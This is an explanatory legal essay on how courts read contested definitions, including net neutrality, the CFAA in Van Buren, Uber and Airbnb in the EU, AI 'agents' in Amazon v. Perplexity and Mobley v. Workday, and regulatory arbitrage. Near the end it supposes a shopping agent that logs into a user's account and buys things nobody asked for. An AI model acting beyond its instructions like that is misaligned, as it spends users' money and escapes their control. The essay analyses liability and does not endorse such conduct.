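| 2002 | Information service | Supreme Court upheld it in 2005 |
| 2015 | Telecommunications service | D.C. Circuit upheld it in 2016 |
| 2018 | Information service | D.C. Circuit largely upheld it in 2019 |
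| 2024 | Telecommunications service | Sixth Circuit struck it down in 2025 |

Congress never changed the definitions, but the FCC changed its interpretation of them when the presidency changed hands. Until 2024, the courts deferred to the agency each time.

*Loper Bright* ended that deference, so three Sixth Circuit judges looked for the best reading themselves in *In re MCP No. 185*, decided on January 2, 2025. They held that internet providers offer only an information service. The judges first had to explain why *Brand X* didn't settle the case, since *Loper Bright* had preserved the results of older rulings. They reasoned that *Brand X* had approved only the FCC's 2002 ruling, and that the 2024 order was a different action.

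The judges relied mainly on the words "offering of a capability". On their reading, a provider doesn't have to store or process any information itself, as long as it gives customers the ability to do so. An internet connection, for example, lets customers retrieve films from Netflix's servers. The FCC objected that telephone service would then be an information service too, since callers retrieve information from the person at the other end. The judges answered that the act means stored information, not thoughts in a friend's head. But voicemail and recorded menus do hold stored information, as the FCC pointed out, so the judges' argument can't rest on the word "capability" alone.

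The judges had stronger evidence from section 230 of the same act, which defines an "interactive computer service" to include an information service "that provides access to the Internet". That definition makes little sense if internet access isn't an information service. The FCC replied that the definition applies only within section 230. That is true of the defined term, but the judges saw no reason to think the ordinary phrases in its definition had a special meaning there.

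The judges wrote that they could now "end the FCC's vacillations". The full court declined to rehear the case in March 2025. In August, the public interest groups that had defended the rules decided not to ask the Supreme Court to revive them. Law360's *In re MCP No. 185* (2025) reports both decisions. Davis Wright Tremaine's *6th Circuit Invalidates FCC's 2024 Network Neutrality Order* (2025) suggests this may be the end of a "20-year saga". State net neutrality laws remain in effect, as Broadband Breakfast's *Sixth Circuit Tosses Net Neutrality* reports, so a provider can have obligations to customers in California that it doesn't have to customers in Texas.

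AI laws raise the *Brand X* question whenever a company sells a product with a regulated component. A laboratory that sells only a chatbot might argue that it offers a system and not the general-purpose model within it. The EU's legislators anticipated this argument in Recital 97 of the AI Act, which treats a provider that builds its own model into a system it sells as having put the model on the market too. Scalia reasoned similarly that a pizzeria that delivers its pizzas also offers delivery.

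*Loper Bright* doesn't protect every AI law from repeated reversals. A future Colorado Attorney General, for example, could rewrite the rules on what "materially influences" a decision without a change to the statute.

### "Exceeds authorized access"

Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to look up a license plate in a police database. He used his own password, but his department allowed searches only for police work. Prosecutors charged him under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, which makes it a crime to obtain information by exceeding "authorized access" to a computer.

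Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a person "exceeds authorized access" by using permitted access to a computer to obtain information "that the accesser is not entitled so to obtain". Van Buren v. United States depended largely on the word "so". The government took it to mean "in those circumstances", and argued that Van Buren was guilty because he was entitled to look up license plates for police work but not for cash. His lawyers said that "so" had to refer to something already mentioned in the definition, and the only method mentioned there was using a computer that one may access. They argued that he was entitled to obtain license plate records that way, whatever his reasons.

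Suppose an employee may open folder Y on the company's network but not folder X. Both sides agreed that she would break the law by taking files from X. Under the government's reading, she would also break it by taking files from Y for a forbidden purpose.

The Supreme Court ruled for Van Buren by six votes to three on June 3, 2021, in an opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett (Congressional Research Service, *Van Buren v. United States*, 2021). Proskauer's *Supreme Court Ends Long Running Circuit Split over CFAA Exceeds Authorized Access* (2021) describes the result as a "gates-up-or-down" approach, in which a person either may or may not enter a given part of a system. The history of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) supported this reading, because the 1984 version had expressly covered people who used their access for purposes outside their authorization, and Congress removed those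 words in 1986.

Justice Clarence Thomas argued in dissent that people ordinarily understand permission to depend on purpose. A valet, for example, may drive a customer's car to the parking lot but may not take it for a joyride.

Thomas's reading is more natural for valets but has worse results for computers. Employers often restrict work computers to business use, and websites set terms that few people read. The Court worried that employees who read the news at work, or people who embellished their dating profiles, would be committing federal crimes. Citing a brief by journalists' groups, it wrote that the government's reading would criminalize a "breathtaking amount of commonplace computer activity". According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press's *Supreme Court narrows CFAA*, the journalists feared prosecution for *scraping*, the automated collection of data from websites,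 which can breach a site's terms of service.

The prosecutors had promised restraint, but the Court didn't think that solved the problem. Barrett presented the consequences as extra support for a conclusion the text had already justified.

As Ohm notes in *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren*, the ruling ended a disagreement between appeals courts that had lasted more than a decade. But a footnote left open whether a "gate" must be technical, such as a password, or whether a contract or written policy can count. Scraping disputes often depend on that question. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit held that the company hiQ probably hadn't broken the hacking law by scraping public LinkedIn profiles, but hiQ still lost later for breaching LinkedIn's user agreement. Amazon has since used the same law against Perplexity, whose AI software shops on customers' behalf.

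A vague word such as "authorized" will cause the same trouble in any AI law that punishes people for using a system outside its permitted purposes. A developer's terms of use can contain dozens of prohibitions, and a legislature that doesn't want every violation to be an offense has to specify which ones are.

### Uber and Airbnb in Europe

In the EU, the dispute was over the definition of an "information society service", a service normally provided for payment "at a distance, by electronic means and at the individual request" of a customer. An EU country may restrict such a service from another EU country only on limited grounds, such as public health, and normally has to notify the European Commission first. Countries have much more freedom to regulate transport.

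A taxi drivers' association in Barcelona sued Uber in October 2014 for connecting passengers with drivers who had no taxi licenses. According to Ilda Durri, a labor law researcher at KU Leuven in Belgium, Uber argued that its app was only a technical platform. The taxi drivers regarded Uber as a transport business.

In *Asociación Profesional Élite Taxi v Uber Systems Spain SL* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union accepted that an app that passes booking information between a driver and a passenger "in principle" meets the definition of an information society service. But it ruled against Uber because the app was part of a larger service whose main component was transport. Without Uber, the drivers wouldn't have offered rides and the passengers wouldn't have found them. Uber also had "decisive influence" over the rides, because it set the maximum fare, collected the money and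 could exclude drivers for poor conduct.

Two years later, Airbnb won a case in which an association of French tourism businesses argued that the company was acting as an estate agent without a license. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-390/18* (2019) gives the facts that distinguished Airbnb from Uber.

| Question | Uber | Airbnb |
|---|---|---|
| Could the two sides find each other without the platform? | Not in practice | Yes, through estate agents, advertisements and other websites |
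| Who set the price? | Uber set at least the maximum fare | The host |
| Who chose the drivers or hosts? | Uber | Airbnb didn't select them |
| Who could handle the payment? | Uber | Airbnb |

The last row shows that handling payments doesn't by itself make a platform a provider of the underlying service. Airbnb also offered insurance and a tool for estimating rents, but the Court treated these as ancillary. The Advocate General, who gives the Court an independent opinion before it rules, had said that the important features differ between markets. Recent developments in European Consumer Law (2019), a blog, reports that he gave price less weight in lodging than in city transport, because location and the standard of the home matter more to guests.

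Because the EU Court of Justice classed Airbnb as an information society service, France couldn't enforce its licensing law against the company without having notified the Commission, even though the law was older than the duty to notify. In 2020 the Court let cities require permits from the hosts instead. The Court classed Uber as a transport service, but that ruling changed less than it might have, because a Spanish judge had already halted Uber's unlicensed service in 2014 and the company had returned with licensed drivers. In 2020 the Court applied the same test to a Romanian app that connected passengers with licensed taxi drivers. The app didn't set fares, and the Court classed it as an information society service.

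Companies that sell AI tools for decisions about people make Uber's argument when they say they only supply technology. Under a test like the EU Court's, a job board that lists vacancies would resemble Airbnb, while a hiring platform that finds the candidates, sets the passing score and rejects everyone below it would resemble Uber, even if its contract described it as a software vendor. The Court took a similar approach in its SCHUFA ruling on credit scores, where it considered how strongly lenders drew on the score.

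### Grammar, function and delay

| Dispute | Date of the wording | Settled | What mostly decided it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autodialers | 1991 | 2021 | Grammar, and the risk of covering every smartphone |
| Internet access | 1996 | 2025 | Deference to the FCC, then text and structure |
| Exceeding authorized access | 1986 | 2021, in part | Grammar, and the risk of criminalizing ordinary computer use |
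| Uber and Airbnb | 1998 | 2017 and 2019 | What each platform did |

American judges also consider function, so the difference between American and European rulings is not simply one of grammar versus function. In 2014, the Supreme Court ruled against the television-streaming company Aereo based on what its service did rather than how its equipment worked. In *Duguid* and *Van Buren*, grammar and practical consequences supported the same side, so neither case shows which the Court would have followed had they conflicted.

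The two cases suggest that American judges worry more about a definition that covers too much than one that covers too little. When the broad readings would have penalized ordinary phone and computer users, the Court counted that against them. When Facebook's reading meant that the autodialer ban would cover few modern devices, the Court told Duguid that his objection was a matter for Congress. A company fighting an AI definition will therefore want to show that the regulator's reading covers calculators and spreadsheets, while the regulator will gain less by showing that the company's reading covers almost nothing.

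Europe settled its question faster partly because of procedure. The Barcelona court sent its questions to the EU's highest court in July 2015, before deciding the case, and had an answer 29 months later. American appeals courts can disagree for years before the Supreme Court takes a case. Differences between state AI laws are in one way harder to settle, because no court can impose a single meaning of "frontier model" on both California and New York.

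### How AI laws differ

Most of these statutes predate the products they ended up governing. Congress defined autodialers in 1991, long before Facebook existed, and the European definition is a decade older than Uber's app, so judges had to guess how legislators would have treated something they had never seen. Legislators knew about chatbots when they drafted SB 53 and the AI Act, and they had specific companies in mind, so a court should find it easier to identify their purpose. New York and Colorado have also revised their laws quickly, whereas Congress left the autodialer definition alone for three decades.

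This advantage probably won't last. The 2020 federal definition of AI predates ChatGPT, and the OECD had to add "content" to its own definition four years after writing it. AI methods change faster than telephone equipment did, so a definition based on a method could become outdated sooner.

The penalties differ too. Judges had good reason to be cautious about a law that carried penalties of prison or $1,500 per text message. A court has less reason to narrow a definition as broad as Colorado's, because being covered costs companies little and the act already excludes calculators.

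Private parties started most of these disputes. Duguid was a private citizen, and a trade association brought the case against Uber. The state AI laws leave enforcement of their main duties to the Attorney General, so companies and regulators may settle most disagreements about definitions in private, as Uber and California did over "autonomous". The next company with the same question would then have no ruling to consult.

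## "Agent" in law and in software

The older cases depended on the meaning of words that legislators or regulators had chosen. Software companies chose the word "agent" themselves, although it already had a settled legal meaning.

In law, an agent is a person or company that acts for somebody else. An *AI agent* is software built on an AI model that takes actions towards a goal, such as searching a shop's website, filling a basket and paying. A court can order a legal agent, but not software, to pay damages, so when an AI agent does harm, the court has to identify a person or company responsible for it.

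### What the word covers

The usual American legal definition of "agent" comes from section 1.01 of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), the American Law Institute's summary of judge-made law on agents. Under that section, the *principal* must show that it wants the agent to act, and the agent must act on the principal's behalf, be subject to its control, and either agree or simply do the work.

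Suppose a woman asks her neighbor to sell her car for at least $5,000, and he sells it for $5,500. He is her agent because he acted for her and she could have told him to raise the price or stop, so the sale binds her. If she had sold the car to a dealer who resold it, the dealer wouldn't have been her agent, because he would have been working for himself.

Software can't be an agent in the legal sense. Wu (2026) points out in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* that agency law treats programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", because a program can't hold rights or owe duties.

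The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every U.S. state has adopted, uses the term "electronic agent" for a program that someone uses to start or answer a transaction "without review or action by an individual". The program doesn't have to use AI. If a warehouse's ordering program buys 500 boxes from a supplier's sales program, the contract can be valid even if nobody on either side knew about it. The act's official comments describe an electronic agent as a tool of the person who uses it, so it isn't an agent in the legal sense.

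Web engineers use "user agent" to mean a browser or other program that requests pages on someone's behalf. Each request carries a label, the *user-agent string*, that identifies the program.

ISO/IEC 22989, a terminology standard for engineers, defines an AI agent as an automated entity that senses and responds to its environment and takes actions to achieve its goals. Read literally, this definition includes thermostats, unless the temperature goal is considered the householder's rather than the device's.

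| Term | Where it comes from | What it is | Can it owe damages? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal agent | Judge-made law, employment statutes | A person or company acting for another, under that other's control | Yes |
| Electronic agent | US laws on electronic contracts | A program that makes or answers transactions with nobody reviewing them | No |
| User agent | Web standards | A browser or similar program | No |
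| AI agent | Engineering standards, marketing | A program that takes in information and acts towards a goal | No |

The EU AI Act doesn't define AI agents. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, people use the term inconsistently, but the Act's definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose AI model cover agents. An agent typically contains a general-purpose model and has an interface, which makes it a system. The Act's bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people therefore apply to agents, as do its transparency rules for systems that interact with people. The Commission can also consider a model's autonomy and use of tools when deciding whether the model has systemic risk. The Commission calls its views on agents preliminary.

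It is easier to bring agents within the Act than to apply its high-risk duties to them, because those duties depend largely on the purpose the provider intended, and an agent can choose its own steps. Suppose an employer tells an office agent, sold for email and scheduling, to "fill the vacancy by Friday", and the agent decides to rank the applicants. Ranking applicants is a high-risk use, but the provider never intended it. Under Article 25, whoever changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties, but the employer would reply that it never asked for a ranking.

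None of the AI statutes described so far defines an AI agent either. In 2026 Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act, a bill that would create a federal framework for agents that serve consumers, according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026). "AGENT" stands for "Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer".

### Amazon v. Perplexity

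In 2025 the AI company Perplexity released Comet, a web browser that runs on the user's own computer. Its optional AI agent, the Assistant, can shop on the user's instructions. Before the release, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that the company's AI products could not use Amazon's store, and it repeated this afterwards. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (the hacking law at issue in *Van Buren*) and California's equivalent.

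A purchase with the Assistant works like this:

1. The shopper types a request, such as "find AA batteries with good reviews".
2. Comet requests a page from Amazon's servers and displays it on her computer.
3. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
4. Perplexity's servers send back an instruction, such as to click on the second result.
5. The Assistant carries out the instruction in Comet, and her computer sends Amazon the next request.

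Perplexity's computers therefore direct what happens on Amazon's site without ever connecting to it.

The two companies also argued about the user-agent string. Perplexity chose not to use one that would let Amazon detect when a shopper had switched on the Assistant, and Amazon could have used that string to block the Assistant. The companies dispute whether Perplexity deliberately altered the string after Amazon first identified and blocked the Assistant.

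On March 9, 2026, federal judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant out of Amazon's password-protected accounts. MediaPost's *Judge Bans Perplexity Shopping Agent From Amazon* quotes her finding that Comet entered those accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". She had indicated at the hearing that the decision was close. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported that the Ninth Circuit paused the order before it took effect.

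Judge Chesney relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 Ninth Circuit decision. Power ran a website that combined people's contacts from several social networks. In a promotion, it caused messages to go out within Facebook to its users' friends, and it continued after Facebook told it to stop. The court held that Power needed permission from Facebook as well as from the users.

At the appeal hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the shopper might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then entered Amazon's computers. Judge John Hinderaker asked whether an AI agent ever has intent, and said the 1986 law was "not really built" for AI. Reuters quoted both judges in a report carried by Stockopedia.

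### The ruling of August 4, 2026

The appeals court threw out the injunction. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc.* (2026), Judge Milan Smith wrote for the three-judge panel that Amazon was unlikely to prove that Perplexity had "accessed" its computers. Amazon also had to show that the access was unauthorized, that Perplexity obtained information from a protected computer, and that Amazon lost at least $5,000 within a year, but the court didn't decide those points.

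The hacking law punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorization. Judge Smith took this to mean a person and called the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". He cited an online dictionary and a section of the federal criminal code that defines "whoever" to include individuals, companies and other organizations.

That section was an odd choice because it defines words for the chapter on firearms, and the hacking law is in a different chapter. Krishnakumar criticized the Supreme Court for reading unrelated statutes together in much the same way. The mistake probably changes nothing, since the default definitions for all federal statutes contain a nearly identical list. But it shows how easily even judges can borrow a definition without the words that limit it.

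"Whoever" excludes the software, but it doesn't determine whether the user in question is the shopper or Perplexity, because companies are on the list too. That depended on the meaning of "access", which the Supreme Court had described in *Van Buren* as entering a computer system or a part of it. Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's, and Judge Smith held that receiving screenshots and sending instructions did not, by themselves, amount to entry. The shopper entered Amazon's system, with the Assistant's help.

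He wrote that *Power Ventures* was not an obstacle because the court in that case had assumed that Power accessed Facebook's computers and had discussed only whether it had permission. He also found Perplexity's preferred precedent imperfect, because it concerned a browser extension that passively copied what Facebook had already sent to the user's computer, while the Assistant actively moves around the site.

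The rule of lenity supported the same result. The hacking law is mainly a criminal statute, and its words must mean the same thing in civil suits as in prosecutions. Judge Smith thought Amazon's reading, even if reasonable, was novel and far from the law's purpose of preventing break-ins. That reading might also have made shoppers criminals, as conspirators or accomplices, for switching on a feature of their own browser.

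The California claim failed for the same reason, but the court's reasoning is weakest here. California's statute also punishes a person who *causes* a computer "to be accessed" without permission, and it defines access to include causing input to a computer. If Perplexity's servers choose the button and the Assistant clicks on it, Perplexity plays a large part in causing that input. Judge Smith accepted that California's definition might be broader, but said only that the question was still who accessed the computer or caused the access. He did not explain why Perplexity wasn't such a person.

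"We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," he wrote. The court decided only what "access" meant on the evidence before it. It left open whether Perplexity might be liable in tort (the law of civil wrongs), and whether a company could control an agent so closely that the company itself gained entry. The court added in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate its site through its terms of service. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, describes retailers as facing agent traffic that "no statute lets them bar". This overstates the ruling, which only assessed Amazon's chances under two statutes, before any trial.

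### Objections to the ruling

The digital rights group EFF, whose brief gave the court its description of how Comet works, called the decision legally and technically correct. The group often advises programmers who fear hacking claims just for building tools that help people use websites in new ways. But several people who like the result doubt that the reasoning will last.

Wu objects that the result depends on where the software runs. AI companies increasingly run agents on their own servers, and OpenAI introduced a ChatGPT agent in 2025 that works on its own virtual computer. A shopper could ask two agents to order the same batteries and get different legal results because one connects to Amazon from her laptop and the other from a data center.

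He would instead ask whose task the agent was carrying out. Courts would presume that an agent carrying out its user's task shares her right to access the website. The website could defeat the presumption by showing that the company had used her login for its own purposes, such as gathering data for a separate product. This would treat the two battery orders alike. The main difficulty is evidence, because a website receives the agent's requests but not the shopper's instructions. Wu replies that the website can examine the requests and get the remaining evidence from the company in a lawsuit, but that is a slow way to decide whether an agent may use the site.

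The court left open how much a company can do to help its users before it becomes the actor itself, and nobody knows where that line is. In a comment on his blog beneath a post by McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the law professor Eric Goldman predicts inconsistent rulings and expensive defenses. There are precedents on both sides. In copyright law, a court held that customers of a remote video recorder made the copies because they pressed the button, but the Supreme Court treated the television service Aereo as the performer. The blog internetcases concludes that the difference is whether the company built the system to produce the forbidden result, and finds Perplexity on the safer side.

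Goldman also worries that if users are the ones accessing Amazon, it might make claims against them. According to IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability*, Amazon's conditions of use address users who "use, allow, enable, or cause the deployment of an Agent", and not companies such as Perplexity. So a contract that defines "Agent" now covers some of what the hacking law wouldn't. Amazon can close a customer's account for breaking that rule, but it would lose the customer, and Wu found no sign in the record that it had done so to anyone using the Assistant.

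### After the ruling

Amazon asked the appeals court to reconsider, arguing that the decision weakened website owners' control over "potentially destructive AI agents" (MediaPost, *Amazon Presses To Ban Perplexity Shopping Agent*, 2026). The court refused on September 10 (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

On September 21 Amazon filed an amended complaint, accusing Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with what Perplexity's own servers did. Constantin (2026) notes in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon now relies more on contract law than on hacking law. The accusation could matter to both the contract and hacking claims. If Amazon could show that Perplexity's servers did connect directly to Amazon's, or controlled the Assistant more closely than the judges had understood, the question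 the judges left open would arise again.

Amazon had begun blocking Muse, an AI assistant from Meta, the evening before. Shoppers saw a message saying that an unauthorized AI agent was breaking the conditions they had agreed to. Amazon complained that Muse didn't identify itself and seemed to store customers' passwords. Meta had said at launch that Muse can use passwords without seeing them. Amazon's own "Buy for Me" feature makes purchases from other retailers' websites.

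### Mobley v. Workday

While Amazon was arguing about software that its maker called an agent, a job applicant was trying to have a software company declared one.

Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, says he applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that used Workday's screening software and was rejected every time, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers (Chang, 2026, *Algorithm as Agent*). Federal laws against discrimination by race, age and disability bind "employers" and "employment agencies". Workday wasn't Mobley's employer, so he first called it an employment agency. The court dismissed that complaint in January 2024 but let him try again, and he then also argued that Workday was the employers' agent.

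In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin allowed part of *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* to proceed. The anti-discrimination statutes define an employer to include "any agent" of an employer, and an earlier appeals court had held that a company becomes such an agent when an employer hands it functions that employers traditionally perform. Rejecting applicants is one such function. Mobley claimed that Workday's software recommended some applicants and rejected others, which Judge Lin had to accept as true in ruling on Workday's motion. She wrote that treating software decision-makers differently from human ones could "potentially gut anti-discrimination laws in the modern era", according to the employment law firm Epstein Becker Green.

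Mobley's argument that Workday was an employment agency failed again, even though the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) had supported it. An employment agency procures employees for an employer or jobs for workers, but Mobley had found the advertisements himself and encountered Workday's software only after deciding to apply.

Workday relied on the presumption that every word in a statute adds something. It argued that if a company that screens applicants for employers is already an "agent", the separate and narrower category of "employment agency" has no purpose. Judge Lin answered that the two categories carry different duties. An employment agency breaks the law if it refuses, for discriminatory reasons, to refer someone, but the rules on hiring, firing, pay and promotion don't apply to it.

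Two examples support her answer. A recruiter who finds candidates independently and never refers women breaks the agency rule, even if no employer has delegated any of its functions to the recruiter. A contractor that sets salaries for an employer, and sets women's lower, is the employer's agent but refers no candidates. The categories overlap, but each covers something the other doesn't, which is all the presumption requires.

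Judge Lin also said that a spreadsheet's maker would not be an agent if an employer used the spreadsheet to sort workers by date of birth and filter out everyone over forty, because the maker would merely have supplied a tool. By Mobley's account, Workday's software did more than apply employers' criteria "in a rote way".

### Does the legal meaning survive *Loper Bright*?

Workday has since argued that the EEOC's support counts for less now that *Loper Bright* has ended deference to government agencies. That argument concerned whether the age discrimination law protects job applicants, but many lawyers assume it also threatens the theory that Workday is an agent. The EEOC also withdrew its guidance on AI in hiring in January 2025.

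Chang disagrees. Title VII, the main employment discrimination statute, doesn't define "agent". In *Nationwide Mutual Insurance v. Darden* (1992), the Supreme Court applied the presumption that an undefined term keeps any settled meaning it has in judge-made law. The settled meaning of "agent" is in the Restatement and didn't come from a government agency. *Loper Bright* requires judges to find a statute's best meaning with the ordinary tools of interpretation, which also lead to the Restatement. Chang adds that neither Mobley's complaint nor Judge Lin's orders relied on deference to the EEOC.

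This is convincing on *Loper Bright*, but the Restatement requires the principal to control the agent, and an employer can't see how Workday's software scores people, let alone direct it. Judge Lin mostly asked whether employers had *delegated* a function, which is easier to show. A court that took Chang's advice and applied the Restatement strictly might find that Workday was an independent contractor.

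Chang answers that the right to control is enough, even if nobody uses it. Employers can switch features off, audit the results, overrule a rejection or end the contract, and the Restatement accepts that a principal may be unable to direct an agent's professional judgment. The power to overrule individual rejections is good evidence of control, but the power to end the contract is poor evidence because every customer has it, including a company that buys electricity.

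Chang also finds it significant that Judge Lin, Mobley's lawyers and California's regulators all arrived at the same idea. But the lawyers and regulators wrote their versions after her order, so their agreement is weak evidence that the idea is right. Since October 2025, California's rules have defined an employer's "agent" as someone who exercises "a function traditionally exercised by the employer", including by means of an automated decision system. A plaintiff suing under California employment law therefore has a written definition based on delegation and may not need the Restatement.

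Software that only recommends is a harder case. In 2024 Workday bought HiredScore, whose products score applicants for recruiters to review. Chang would call the company an agent if recruiters almost never depart from the scores, and a toolmaker if they treat the scores as one consideration among several. In the earlier example of a recruiter with 1,000 applicants, the software company would be an agent with respect to the 950 whose files nobody opened, but might not be with respect to the 50 whose files she read. One company could be an agent for some customers and a toolmaker for others, depending on how carefully their staff review applicants, which it can't easily observe.

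Other plaintiffs have avoided the word "agent." A January 2026 lawsuit against Eightfold, which also sells hiring recommendations, relied on consumer reporting laws instead.

### The rulings of 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 Judge Lin gave preliminary approval for older applicants across the country to join the age claim. Workday disclosed that its software had processed about 1.1 billion applications in the period concerned. In July she included the HiredScore features, rejecting Workday's argument that they were a separate product built on separate technology. Whether a customer is included therefore depends on what the software did for it, whatever the software's brand. According to Chang, Workday can leave a customer out only if it shows that its software produced no scores or rankings for that customer, or that the customer didn't rely on the AI features when screening applicants.

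On March 6, 2026, she ruled that the age discrimination law covers applicants, and that the earlier decision on this point still stood after the end of deference. HR Dive reported that she dismissed some California claims and one plaintiff's disability claim, but gave the plaintiffs a chance to correct them. In *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, the lawyer Heather Bussing wrote that the order had attracted too much attention and summed it up as "not much, carry on". On March 27, Workday asked for permission to appeal early, and the plaintiffs filed their third amended complaint.

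In June, Judge Lin let applicants from outside California pursue age discrimination claims under California's employment law because Workday is headquartered there and allegedly took part in the misconduct from there (Miller 2026, *Workday must face nationwide discrimination claims over AI tools*). Workday had asked her to dismiss parts of the latest complaint, but the law firm Duane Morris reports that she let most of it proceed.

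These rulings decide who may sue and over what. The plaintiffs have yet to prove that Workday was an agent or that its software discriminated.

### One status, two effects

The Ninth Circuit found that software its maker calls an agent was not a legal actor, and treated the customer as the person responsible. Judge Lin accepted that a software supplier that denies being an agent might legally be one, and might be the person responsible. The rulings are consistent, because both courts treated the software as something that people use and looked for the person responsible for it.

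The statutes explain much of the difference. The hacking law covers whoever enters a computer, and the supplier's machines never connected to Amazon's. Employment law covers whoever makes the hiring decision for an employer, wherever the machines are. People can also go to prison for breaking the hacking law, so judges resolve doubts about its meaning in the defendant's favor. Judge Lin was applying civil laws, and she worried more about letting discrimination escape liability.

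Being a legal agent also has opposite effects in the two fields. Workday doesn't want the label because it brings an employer's liability, while Perplexity might welcome it. If Perplexity were the shopper's agent, it could argue that it shared her right to enter her own account, just as she could send a friend to collect a parcel. Wu's presumption is a version of that argument. *Power Ventures* is an obstacle to it, because users' permission wasn't enough in that case once Facebook had objected.

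A label seldom settles legal status. Under the Restatement, a company that is really an agent remains one even if its contract calls it an "independent contractor", and selling a program as an "agent" doesn't give it legal duties. But marketing language can still become evidence. Amazon quoted Perplexity's claim that the Assistant "behaves like an efficient human shopper" to argue that the Assistant acted by itself, and California similarly quoted Tesla's advertisements.

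### An agent nobody instructed

Both courts considered software that did roughly what a customer wanted. Suppose instead that a company runs a shopping agent entirely on its own servers. In spring, a woman gives it her Amazon password and tells it to buy printer ink. In November, without further instruction, it logs in to her account, predicts that she is running low, and orders more.

The Assistant's defense would mostly fail, because the company's computers connected to Amazon directly, while hers did nothing and she gave no command. The software would still be a tool, but the company would now most likely be the one using it. Amazon would also have to prove that the company acted *intentionally*. Deliberately building a service that logs in to people's accounts may be enough, but no employee knew of this visit, and the rule of lenity would favor the company if the point were unclear. The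 court would then reach the question the Ninth Circuit avoided, whether her permission was enough after Amazon had objected.

Under Wu's test, the answer would depend on why the agent logged in. Buying ink might be part of her old errand, but copying prices for the company's own database would not be.

Suppose a hiring agent on a supplier's servers rejects an applicant without asking anybody. If the employer had delegated its screening to the supplier, the situation is the same as in *Mobley*. Workday's customers don't give an instruction for each applicant either, and the less they take part, the more they have delegated. But suppose the employer bought only a program to schedule interviews, and the agent began rejecting people on its own. The employer never asked for that, so the supplier probably wasn't acting as its legal agent in those rejections. The supplier wasn't procuring employees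 either, so it probably wasn't an employment agency. If the employer noticed and kept the results, it might adopt the rejections as its own. If it never noticed, the applicant would have a much harder case against the supplier.

| Situation | Who enters, under the hacking law | Is the supplier an agent, under employment law? |
|---|---|---|
| Software on the customer's computer, following her instructions | The customer, on *Perplexity*'s facts | No, if it only applies the employer's criteria |
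| Software on the supplier's servers, doing a task the customer assigned | Open | Possibly, if the task is screening applicants |
| Software on the supplier's servers, doing something nobody asked for | Probably the supplier | Probably not, unless the employer adopts the result |

In the last row, where nobody gave an instruction, the supplier is more exposed to liability under the hacking law, because there is no user to name as the person who entered. But it is less exposed under this part of employment law, because a legal agent needs a principal who wanted it to act. An applicant would then have to find another law that applies to the supplier directly.

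The ink order also raises the question of who has to pay. Under the laws on electronic contracts, a program can make a binding purchase with nobody watching, but the federal law requires that the program's action be "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The woman may owe the money if the program is her electronic agent, or the company may if the program is its agent. The definition of an electronic agent depends on who used the program, and in November neither of them was using it in any ordinary sense.

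Since January 1, 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend against a civil claim in California by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The rule doesn't determine whether the woman or the company pays for the ink.

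## How companies design products to fall outside a definition

After the Ninth Circuit's ruling for Perplexity, a company that runs its shopping agent on the customer's laptop is legally safer than one that runs the same agent on its own servers. A company that moves its software for that reason is practicing *regulatory arbitrage*. It changes only the feature that the law tests.

### When arbitrage pays

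The law professor Victor Fleischer gave the standard account of regulatory arbitrage in his 2010 article *Regulatory Arbitrage*. He defined it as "the manipulation of the structure of a deal" to exploit a gap between the deal's economic substance and its legal treatment (quoted in Pollman 2019, *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits*). His example is a company that would do best to incorporate in Delaware but picks Bermuda to save tax, without otherwise changing its business. He called such planning rational as long as the savings exceed the extra costs.

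Suppose a state requires a yearly audit of any software that gives job applicants a numerical score, and the audit costs $400,000. A vendor could instead show recruiters a color, from dark green to red, for $50,000 a year. Recruiters prefer numbers, so the vendor would also lose $100,000 a year in sales. The redesign would still save $250,000 a year, and the software would rank applicants as before. But if there is a 20 percent chance each year that a court will treat the colors as scores and fine the vendor $1 million, the expected fine is $200,000 and the saving falls to $50,000. At 30 percent, the vendor can expect to lose $50,000. Redesigning a product to avoid a definition therefore saves the most when the definition is clear, compliance is expensive and the redesign is cheap.

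Fleischer also listed professional, ethical and political constraints on companies, though he thought the first two almost trivial in practice. Pollman adds public opinion, and points to London's refusal in 2017 to renew Uber's license after a run of scandals.

The vendor would comply with the law if it stopped ranking applicants, and would break it if it kept the scores but hid them from the state. By using colors, it breaks no rule on a literal reading while openly continuing the practice that the state wanted audited.

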